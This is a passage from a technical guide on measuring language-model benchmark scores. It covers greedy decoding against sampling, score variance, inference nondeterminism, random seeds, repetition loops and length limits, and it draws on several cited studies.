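| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

### What greedy decoding removes and what it leaves

Under greedy decoding, if it works as intended, each item gets the same mark on every run. Each $p_i$ becomes 0 or 1, so the run-to-run term disappears and the item sampling term remains. Greedy decoding also changes the item sampling term, so the table does not show that the standard error would fall from 4.6 points to 2.3, as it does with unlimited repeats.

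Suppose greedy decoding gives the right answer on the easy and medium items, where the right answer is the likeliest one, and a wrong answer on all 20 hard items. The marks are now 80 ones and 20 zeros, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the standard error for the wider population is 4.0 points. The item sampling error has risen from 2.3 to 4.0 because decoding has pushed chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 out to the extremes. (The score has also moved from 69 to 80, a systematic error if the evaluator wanted to know how the model does when it samples.)

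The rise happens because answers are marked 0 or 1. If a randomly drawn item gets one such mark, and the average mark is $m$, the total variance is $m(1-m)$ however the model decodes. In the sampled version of the example, the total is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, the sum of an item part of 0.0549 and a repetition part of 0.159. Lowering the temperature moves variance from the repetition part to the item part, and the total changes only if the average score does. Miller gives a case where the average doesn't change. If the chances $p_i$ on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the item part is 1/12 and the repetition part is 1/6. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, so the repetition part disappears and the item part triples to 1/4.

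Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from the randomness of the models' answers at 0.8 and from the items at 0.2.

One greedy answer per item therefore gives about as much information about the wider population as one sampled answer per item, even though rerunning greedy decoding produces the same answer each time. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature to reduce variance unless they want to study the model at that lower temperature.

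When the model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, a better way to remove the repetition noise is to use the probability of the correct token as the mark. That probability is $p_i$ itself, so 100 calls in the example would give the 2.3 points that otherwise take unlimited repeats. This method fails when the model has to write out its working first, because the chance of a right answer then depends on every path the working could take. It also has the problem that Hua and colleagues encountered when comparing option probabilities, because the model may not have written any of the listed options.

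### Repeats against more items

With 500 calls, the evaluator in the example gets a smaller standard error from one answer to each of 500 items (2.1 points) than from five answers to each of 100 items (2.9 points). Even unlimited repeats of the 100 items would give a less precise score than the 500 items. If new items cost nothing, one answer per item is always the most precise use of a fixed number of calls.

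How much repeated runs help on a real benchmark depends on how often the model is inconsistent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. About 80% of the problems were solved on either all five runs or none, so there was little noise to average away. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most inconsistent one, compared with 49% in the invented example. Zhou and colleagues note that these results come from one benchmark at one fairly low temperature, and that repeats would help more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

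Wang found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the noise from random answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of items, which makes repeats very worthwhile. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. The higher temperature explains part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from what each study measured. Zhou and colleagues looked at the uncertainty in one model's score, while Wang looked at the uncertainty in the difference between two models on the same items. If two models both have a 0.3 chance of answering a hard item correctly, the item's difficulty cancels out of the difference, but the randomness in their separate answers does not. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the item part of the standard error of a difference was typically less than half the part from random answers. Repeats are therefore more useful for finding out which of two similar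 models is better than for reporting a single model's score.

Items are rarely free, either. Someone has to write each new one, check its answer and make sure that it is not already in the models' training data. If an item costs $c_p$ to obtain and each answer costs $c_g$ to generate, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise number of answers per item under a fixed budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

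In the 100-item example, the first fraction is about 2.9, so the best $K$ is about 5 if a new item costs as much as ten answers. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the first fraction was about 0.28, so the best $K$ would be under 2 at the same relative cost. Five runs would be worthwhile there only if a new problem cost as much as about 88 answers.

Evaluators who repeat items may also mistakenly treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence. In the example, the 500 answers (five for each of 100 items) would then give a standard error of 2.1 points. That is too small for the wider population of items, where the correct figure is 2.9, because the answers cover only 100 distinct items. It is too large for a claim about these 100 items alone, where the correct figure is the run-to-run 1.8. Zhou and colleagues found larger discrepancies in their data, where the margin from pooling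 all answers was about half the correct width for the wider population and about twice the correct width for the fixed benchmark. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

When a benchmark has no items left to add, further model calls may reduce error more if they go to extra prompts rather than repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) considers how to divide calls among items, prompt variants and repeats. On MMLU, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance, so the calls went to new items first. After the 170 available items ran out, a strategy that only adds items could not reduce the error any further, while averaging over prompt variants reduced it to about half that level.

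### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

The argument so far assumes that greedy decoding gives the same answer every time. In practice, identical requests at temperature 0 often get different answers because of numerical rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010. A language model computes each raw score from a very large number of such additions, often in a 16-bit format called *bfloat16* that keeps only two or three significant digits.

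The order in which numbers are added can change from one request to the next because a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that when the batch is large, each processor core adds up a whole list of numbers by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single list across several cores and then adds the partial sums. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which an evaluator can't see or control.

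Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, had earlier attributed the varying order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab objects that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit identical results, and that a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. On this account, the randomness in repeated calls to one service comes from other users' traffic. Different graphics processors and software versions also add numbers in different orders, which matters when two laboratories try to reproduce each other's scores.

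Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in a token's raw score (its logit) can change the output only if the top two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of the same question that chose different words. In one, the model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". The probabilities in the first run correspond to a gap of 0.125 between the two logits, which is also the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were that large, a single rounding step would turn the lead into a tie.

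*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding noise affects token probabilities most between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The softmax formula predicts this pattern, because a small change $\delta$ in a token's raw score changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 0.25$\delta$ at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01$\delta$ at $p = 0.99$.

Once the two runs split, each later token is based on different text, so the answers can become very different. Longer answers are more likely to split. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a 100-token answer would change in about 1% of runs, while a reasoning model's 5,000 tokens of working would change in about 39%.

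Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

### Batch-invariant inference

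The lab then replaced the operations that depend on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, an approach called *batch-invariant inference*. All 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the model slower. On a server with one graphics processor and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that developers of SGLang, a program for running open models, later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In one of their tests, with prompts of different lengths mixed in random batches, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials and the deterministic mode produced one. They recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

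vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for another widely used program, describes the feature as still in beta. Its list of validated models runs from small ones up to DeepSeek-V3.1 and the larger open GPT model, gpt-oss-120b. Even with the feature on, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of the software.

Yuan and colleagues instead propose doing the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, so that rounding errors are too small to change many tokens. Their software still stores the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory. An evaluator who uses a commercial model through its provider's interface cannot apply either remedy, because the provider runs the server.

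### How far scores move at temperature 0

Eighty different biographies of Feynman could all receive the same score, because a benchmark usually scores only the final answer, and both "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would pass most checks. Variation in scores matters more to evaluators than variation in text.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, 2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have removed all randomness, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

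| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The reasoning models' scores vary more, as the argument about length predicts. However, much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from their size. By the variance formula, the same amount of noise per item produces a standard deviation about four times larger on 30 items than on 500. The standard deviation of 9.15 points is also about the largest that independent noise can produce on 30 items, since even a coin toss on every problem gives only 9.1 points. The 9.15 is based on only 12 scores and is probably somewhat too high.

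*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller numbers for rounding noise. The study ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing one thing at a time, and measured the standard deviation of accuracy as a percentage of its mean. This was 0.61% for batch size, 0.52% for numerical precision and 0.48% for the type of graphics processor. For a model that scores 70, these are standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Rounding noise therefore matters little on a multiple-choice test where the model only has to produce one token, unless two models are less than a point apart.

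Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mainly found that benchmark scores change with the current date, which chat models often receive in a hidden part of the prompt. The same benchmark run on two days therefore sends the model slightly different text. On the same MMLU test, changing only the date produced a variation of 0.78%, as much as rewording the system prompt. Across nine open models and every date in 2024, the gap between the best and worst dates on GSM8K averaged 7.75 points and reached 14.42. These gaps overstate the typical variation, because the best and worst of 365 noisy scores normally lie about six standard deviations apart. The average gap corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points, and the largest to about 2.4. No date was reliably better than another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, or fixing it and reporting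 it.

They also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1, at temperature 0 with reasoning switched off. They ran three multiple-choice benchmarks twice a day for seven days. The two runs on each day always gave identical scores, but scores changed from one day to another, by up to 4 points on GPQA. Repeating a benchmark on the same day would therefore not have revealed this variation.

Two other studies measured variation in the output text rather than in the score. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated requests at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose the term *background temperature* for the effective randomness of a model's outputs when the nominal setting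 is 0. Some benchmark developers now acknowledge this randomness. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, does not claim that its temperature-0 runs are exactly reproducible, and it marks with an asterisk the reasoning models that do not accept the setting.

The variance formula also covers this leftover noise if $p_i$ is the chance that a greedy answer to item $i$ is right under varying server conditions. This chance is 0 or 1 for most items and somewhere in between for a few. An evaluator can measure the noise by running the benchmark greedily twice, preferably on different days, and counting the items whose marks differ. If a share $d$ of the $n$ items differ, the run-to-run standard deviation is about $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$. For example, if 6 of 100 items differ, it is about 1.7 percentage points.

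Counting changed items works much better than comparing the two total scores, because gains and losses can cancel in the totals. In Wang's simulated example with 100 items and five runs, the variance of an estimate based on the five totals was about 500 times that of an estimate based on the individual items.

### What a fixed random seed guarantees

Some evaluators sample at an ordinary temperature and fix the random seed, hoping to keep the model's normal behaviour and still get a repeatable score. In the duck-egg example at temperature 1, the software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "9" if that number is below 0.665. With the same seed, it draws the same number on the next run, and if the probabilities are also the same, it writes the same token.

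The probabilities may differ between runs, for the same reasons that affect greedy decoding. If the drawn number is 0.6649 and rounding moves the probability of "9" to 0.6648, the model writes "8" instead. A seed therefore gives exact repetition only with batch-invariant software on the same hardware. Both SGLang and vLLM support this combination at temperatures above 0. Under greedy decoding the software draws no random numbers, so the seed has no effect.

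Providers of commercial models make weaker promises about repeatability. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that a fixed seed with otherwise identical settings gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Each response also includes a *system fingerprint*, a code for the server configuration that changes when OpenAI updates its servers. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI does not guarantee the same answer, and Microsoft warns that some variation is still common and that longer outputs vary more. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed parameter in one of its interfaces, so evaluators should check that it still works.

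Fixing the seed also doesn't make the score more accurate. In the 100-item example, a sampled run with a fixed seed might give 73 every time, although the expected score is 69. That score is still subject to the 4.0 points of run-to-run noise, but repeated runs no longer reveal it. Wang notes that fixing the seed has one advantage over greedy decoding, because the expected score over all possible seeds stays at 69, whereas lowering the temperature can change it. Wang calls both methods brittle because they fix the result only for exactly the same model. With a new version of the model, the same seed gives a new draw.

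vLLM sets its seed to 0 by default so that results stay consistent from run to run, even at temperatures above 0. An evaluator who runs the same script five times at temperature 0.7 to get five independent samples may instead get five copies of one sample and a run-to-run variance of zero. Independent samples require a different seed for each run.

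## When greedy decoding gives a misleading score

A greedy score can be the same on every run and still be a poor measure of how well a model works in use. In the earlier 100-item example, greedy decoding raised the score from 69 to 80, assuming it always gives the more likely outcome, right or wrong. The 50 easy items go from 0.9 marks each to 1, which adds 5 marks in total. The 30 medium items go from 0.6 to 1 and add 12. The 20 hard items go from 0.3 to 0 and take away 6. If the product uses sampling, its users will get about 31 wrong answers in every 100, rather than the 20 implied by the greedy score.

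The bias depends on how a model's chances of answering correctly vary across items, so it may not cancel when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose a second model has a 0.95 chance on 70 of the items and a 0.45 chance on the other 30. Sampling gives it 66.5 + 13.5 = 80 marks. Greedy decoding gives it 70, because it loses all 30 items on which it has a 0.45 chance. The second model leads by 11 points under sampling, but the first leads by 10 under greedy decoding. Repeating the greedy runs would produce the same wrong ranking.

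Greedy decoding can hide rare behaviour completely. If a model has a 10% chance of complying with each harmful request in a safety test, and greedy decoding always gives the likelier outcome, the test would show no compliance, even though about one in ten sampled answers would comply.

### When the likeliest token leads to the wrong answer

Greedy decoding can miss a model's most likely answer, because the most probable first token may lead to a less common one.

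In an invented example based on the duck-egg problem, the model can start its answer in three ways. With probability 0.4 it multiplies all 16 eggs by $2, forgets the seven that Janet uses, and answers 32. With probability 0.35 it starts from the eggs she eats, and with probability 0.25 from the eggs she bakes with. Both of these openings lead to the correct answer, 18. Sampling therefore gives the right answer in 60% of runs, while greedy decoding always takes the first opening and answers 32.

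Lower temperatures fall between these two results. If each opening is a single token and the model then follows its path without further variation, the softmax formula gives these chances of a right answer:

| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering 18 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 21% | 0% |

Greedy decoding misses the right answer because that answer's probability is split between two openings. An evaluator who sampled many answers and took the most common one would get 18.

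Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, ran a similar comparison on 300 competition math problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. Greedy decoding solved 61.7% of the problems, a single answer sampled at temperature 0.6 solved 73.3%, and the most common of 16 sampled answers solved 89.3%. If greedy decoding reliably gave the model's most common answer, the first and last figures would be close.

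Greedy decoding can also give a model credit for a problem it usually gets wrong. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows a GSM8K problem about a boy who signs up for ten karate classes for $60. The problem asks how many he can miss before the classes he attends cost more than $10 each. The answer is 4, because $60 over six classes is $10 each. Qwen2-7B gave 4 under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy answer's reasoning was wrong too. It divided 60 by 10 to get $6 a class, then subtracted 6 from the ten classes and got 4 by luck. Greedy decoding marks this item correct on every run, although the model's chance of getting it right when sampling is about 0.11.

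### The 2024 evidence in favour of greedy decoding

Song and colleagues also made the standard comparison between greedy decoding and sampling. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Developers have since replaced all seven models. Each model answered every item once greedily and 16 to 128 times by sampling at temperature 1. The table gives the difference in points between greedy accuracy and average sampled accuracy (greedy minus sampled) for six of their benchmarks. For Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the score is a win rate against another model's answers.

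| Benchmark | Average over seven models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | +15.8 | +5.5 to +26.7 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | +3.9 | −0.1 to +7.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | +3.8 | +0.7 to +11.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | +0.9 | −2.9 to +2.7 |
| MixEval (mostly short answers) | +0.7 | −0.2 to +2.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | −0.4 | −2.4 to +2.4 |

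Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most tasks, with by far the largest gap on programming. A single bad token can make a program fail its tests. If sampling at temperature 1 makes a fatal error once every 200 tokens on average, a 100-token program has only a 61% chance of avoiding one. Multiple-choice and short-answer items leave less room for errors, and the two methods score nearly the same on them.

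AlpacaEval was the exception. On it, sampling scored higher than greedy decoding for six of the seven models, though never by more than 2.4 points. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's requests are easier and that about half of them ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's requests involve coding.

The decoding method also changed rankings. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.2 points under greedy decoding but trailed it by 2.3 points under sampling.

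### Repetition loops

Results for reasoning models point the other way. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics. They tested each trained version on six mathematics benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and once by sampling four answers per problem at temperature 0.6.

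For Qwen2.5-Math, every greedy average was within 1.7 points of the sampled one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the reasoning model that Fan also tested, greedy averages were lower than sampled ones by 10.5 points for one trained version and by 12 to 18 points for the others. Greedy decoding also produced differences that sampling didn't show. Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing 56 training problems, and the resulting reasoning models averaged 56.8 to 57.3 with sampling and 39.3 to 45.1 with greedy decoding. The method that came first with sampling came third with greedy decoding.

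They attribute the gap to *repetition loops*, in which a model repeats the same passage until the software cuts it off. When they ran the two untrained models greedily on their training problems, about a fifth of the answers ended in a word-for-word loop. Those loops made up 41.8% of the tokens from Qwen2.5-Math and 32.4% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

A loop continues because each copy of a passage makes the next copy more probable. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of each token changed when they removed the question from the prompt. The average change for Qwen2.5-Math was 0.0998 before a loop began and 0.0012 inside one. Once in a loop, the model predicts the next token almost entirely from its own repeated text rather than from the question.

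Greedy decoding can't leave a loop while the next repeated token remains the most probable one, but sampling can. Suppose the loop is a 20-token sentence and each repeated token has a probability of 0.99. At temperature 1, sampling departs from the sentence on 18% of passes, and 87% of runs leave the loop within ten passes. At temperature 0.6, if a single alternative holds the other 0.01, the repeated token's probability rises to about 0.9995, and only 9% of runs leave within ten passes. At the temperatures evaluators usually choose, sampling therefore probably helps mostly by preventing loops from becoming established, while the next token is still less predictable.

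Repetition loops can also make greedy scores unstable between set-ups. Jiang and Fan both tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any reinforcement learning, on different sets of problems from the MATH benchmark. The sampled scores were close, at 33.5% and 31.5%. The greedy scores were 40.6% for Jiang and colleagues and 12.7% for Fan, who found that 63% of the model's greedy answers fell into loops. The prompt templates probably differed too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that when a model is prone to looping, a greedy score can depend heavily on details that barely affect a sampled one.

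### Length limits

A response stuck in a loop reaches the *length limit*, the maximum number of tokens the evaluator allows, before the model gives a result. Useful working can also reach the limit. In both cases the script finds no answer and gives 0, so the score depends on both the model's ability and the evaluator's choice of limit.

Fan's data show how much of the gap this can explain. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill got 38.3% of the problems wrong, and 92% of those failures, or about 35% of all problems, had hit the length limit. Fan then stopped the model's reasoning at various points and made it answer. For 54.8% of the failures that had hit the limit, or about 19% of all problems, at least one stopping point gave the right answer. Adding these to the 61.7% solved with greedy decoding gives roughly 81%.

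When Fan made the model answer at the limit during sampling, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.2%. Almost the whole gap between the methods disappears once the model has to answer. (The 81% for greedy decoding is somewhat generous, since an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which stopping point gives the right answer.)

Jiang and colleagues may also have used different token limits for greedy and sampled answers. They capped greedy answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill at 12,288 tokens, while an appendix gives a cap of 32,768 for sampled ones. If the caps did differ, some of the 12 to 18 point difference came from the higher cap and not from the decoding rule.

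The limit can also distort a comparison between two versions of one model. Fan trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 60 steps of reinforcement learning and measured gains of 1.0 to 5.5 points under ordinary marking. When both versions had to answer on reaching the limit, the difference ranged from −0.9 to +1.5 points. The training had mostly taught the model to finish in time, which helps users but is not the same as improving its mathematics.

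An evaluator can check whether the length limit is affecting scores by counting the answers that reached it and rerunning those items with a limit two or four times as long. A model that was still working through the problem will often finish, but one stuck in a loop will not. Marking a cut-off answer wrong is correct if the product has the same limit. If the product allows longer answers, doing so biases the score against models that write at length.

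### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies from 2026 found little or no effect of decoding on their main results. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how many points a model gains when a prompt asks it to reason step by step instead of answering directly. The study reran five open models on MATH-500 at temperature 0.7 instead of greedy decoding. In one version of the direct answer, the prompt requested it, and in the other, the software forced it by cutting the model off after a few words. The average gain changed by −0.2 points against the requested answer and −0.7 against the forced one, and both intervals included zero.

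This is good evidence that greedy decoding did not distort those gains. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because a gain is the difference between two scores and would have stayed the same if sampling had lowered both by 5 points. Ariel and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of any model that had one, which removes most of the long reasoning in which loops develop.

In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial reasoning models that reason at length before answering. Each model had to write a program that builds a 3D object, such as a lobster or a sink, from a description or a set of pictures. The researchers ran three of Google's Gemini 3 models three times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, results at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1 were indistinguishable. The programs Pro wrote from descriptions ran successfully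 69.2%, 68.4% and 69.3% of the time at those temperatures. Temperature 2 was the worst setting for all three models.

The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0 it used about 63,000 reasoning tokens per object, compared with about 4,000 at 0.7, and the cost of one pass through the 212 objects rose from $2.47 to $20.34. Many of these answers probably reached the output cap of 65,536 tokens. That pattern would fit repetition loops, although Gao and colleagues did not examine the reasoning text. Pro's reasoning was shorter at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

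These studies disagree partly because they compared greedy decoding with sampling at different temperatures. Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, Fan and Jiang at 0.6, and Ariel at 0.7. For some models, this difference in temperature changes the score more than greedy decoding does. The table gives Fan's results for a single sampled answer to each of the 300 mathematics problems.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Difference |
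|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 39.2% | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30.3% | 43.6% | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3% | 59.0% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning off) | 77.3% | 78.1% | 0.8 |

Models like Llama-3.2-3B assign a fair amount of probability to poor tokens, and sampling at temperature 1 sometimes selects them. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 prevents much of the resulting damage, so greedy decoding then has a smaller advantage over sampling. Greedy decoding's large leads over sampling in 2024 were partly due to older models and a high sampling temperature.

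Training is another part of the explanation, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. Fan measured this effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, the model solved 38.8% of MATH-500 at temperature 1 and 51.5% at 0.6. After 150 training steps, it solved 51.4% and 55.7%, so the gap between the temperatures shrank from 12.7 points to 4.3. On five test sets, the trained model's accuracy at 0.6 was within 1.4 points of the untrained model's accuracy with greedy decoding.

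Training can also remove loops. The same kind of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math's greedy accuracy on MATH-500 from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps, mostly because the model stopped repeating the problem. That is probably why the trained Qwen2.5-Math models in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues scored about the same under both methods, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept writing long answers and looping, did not.

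These explanations suggest that greedy decoding is likely to overstate the performance of an older or lightly trained model deployed at a high temperature, especially on code. It is likely to understate the performance of a small reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, especially under a tight length limit. For a well-trained model that gives short answers, the choice of decoding method may hardly matter. The evidence is most limited for the largest reasoning models, since the reasoning model that Fan and Jiang both tested has only 1.5 billion parameters and Gao's comparison covers one company's models on one unusual task.

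### Commercial models that no longer accept a temperature

Evaluators can no longer choose greedy decoding for several leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) returns an error, as it has since Claude Opus 4.7. Recent versions of Anthropic's Python software no longer include these settings.

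Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting. This is more dangerous for an evaluator than an error, because an old script that asks for temperature 0 will seem to work, and the evaluator may report sampled answers as greedy ones. Gao and colleagues note that Google had already warned against temperatures below 1 for its earlier Gemini 3 models.

OpenAI restricts the temperature setting when its models reason. Evaluators could avoid this restriction with some models by turning reasoning off, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did when they ran GPT-5.1 at temperature 0. But Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. Even where turning it off works, the evaluation tests a different configuration from the one most users have.

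Some commercial models still accept a temperature of 0, but this doesn't always make their answers repeatable. Ariel and colleagues sent 20 prompts twice to Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at temperature 0, with its reasoning mode off, and checked whether each reply was longer than 16 tokens. For 3 of the 20 prompts, the result changed the second time.

An evaluator can test whether a service applies a requested temperature of 0 by sending one prompt 20 times and comparing the openings of the answers. Greedy answers tend to share a long opening, as the 1,000 answers about Feynman did, whereas answers sampled at temperature 1 often differ within the first sentence. The test is less reliable for models that hide their reasoning, because two runs may have diverged in the hidden reasoning long before the first visible word.

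Without a temperature setting, the main control left is usually the effort level, which sets how much a model reasons before answering. It can affect scores more than temperature did. On *3DCodeBench*, about 19 percentage points more of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs ran at high reasoning than at minimal, while the strongest models changed by less than 5 points. Anthropic also changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to test the levels again on their own evaluations. Two scores at "high" effort from different versions may therefore reflect different amounts of reasoning.

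The length limit also needs checking. Claude Opus 5 reasons by default, and its maximum token setting covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. A script written for Opus 4.8, which reasoned only when asked, may have a limit that was enough for short answers but cuts Opus 5 off before it finishes reasoning. Anthropic recommends starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens at the two highest effort levels.

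### Comparing greedy scores with sampled ones

Many leaderboards list open-weight models next to commercial ones. If an evaluator runs the open models greedily, out of habit or to save money, but samples the commercial ones because sampling is the only option, the two groups' scores will have different biases. In the 100-item example, the same model's scores under the two methods would differ by 11 points.

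Song and colleagues' GSM8K results show how this would look with real models:

| Model | Greedy | Sampled at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 |

If GPT-4-Turbo could only be run with its default sampling, a leaderboard that used greedy decoding for the open models would have shown it nearly tied with Qwen2-7B, at 83.8 to 83.5. With sampling for both, the gap is 11.8 points. Qwen2-7B would also have ranked just above Yi-1.5-9B, which beats it by 9 points when both sample.

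For reasoning models, greedy decoding can instead understate the score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% with sampling on Fan's problems, so a leaderboard that decoded it greedily but sampled a commercial rival would understate its score by more than 11 points and leave the rival's unchanged. An evaluator can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the size and sign of the gap depend on the model, the task and the length limit.

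The simplest remedy is to sample from every model. Jiang and colleagues did this in their main results because they judged a single greedy answer to be a poor measure of the reasoning model. However, using the same temperature for every model could still bias the comparison. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 15 points and Qwen3-4B's by less than 1, so a common temperature of 1 would penalise models whose developers intended a lower one. To estimate what users get, evaluators should run each commercial model at its provider's default temperature and each open model at the temperature its developer recommends or its product uses, which they can check in a pilot.

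The margins of error also need to be comparable. Perfect agreement between a greedy model's runs doesn't make its score more precise than a commercial model's, because the error from sampling items remains. If the evaluator draws the same number of sampled answers per item from every model, all the margins can be calculated in the same way. The evaluator can also measure success within several attempts, which isn't possible with greedy decoding because its repeats are nearly identical. On Fan's problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill found the right answer at least once in 16 samples 92.7% of the time.

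An evaluator who has run the open models greedily can still publish those scores beside the sampled ones. The difference between the two is useful to anyone who plans to deploy an open model and can choose how it decodes. But the greedy scores should not determine how open models rank against commercial models that only sample.

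## Running a pilot to choose prompts and decoding settings

In a pilot, the evaluator draws items that represent the benchmark, writes candidate prompts, and repairs faults in answer extraction and length limits. The evaluator then scores every combination of prompt and decoding setting on the same items, chooses one by a rule fixed in advance, and freezes it. An evaluator who wants the average over users' prompts follows the same steps but keeps all the prompts and chooses only the decoding settings. For a fixed deployment, the pilot is mainly for finding faults.

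### Drawing the pilot items

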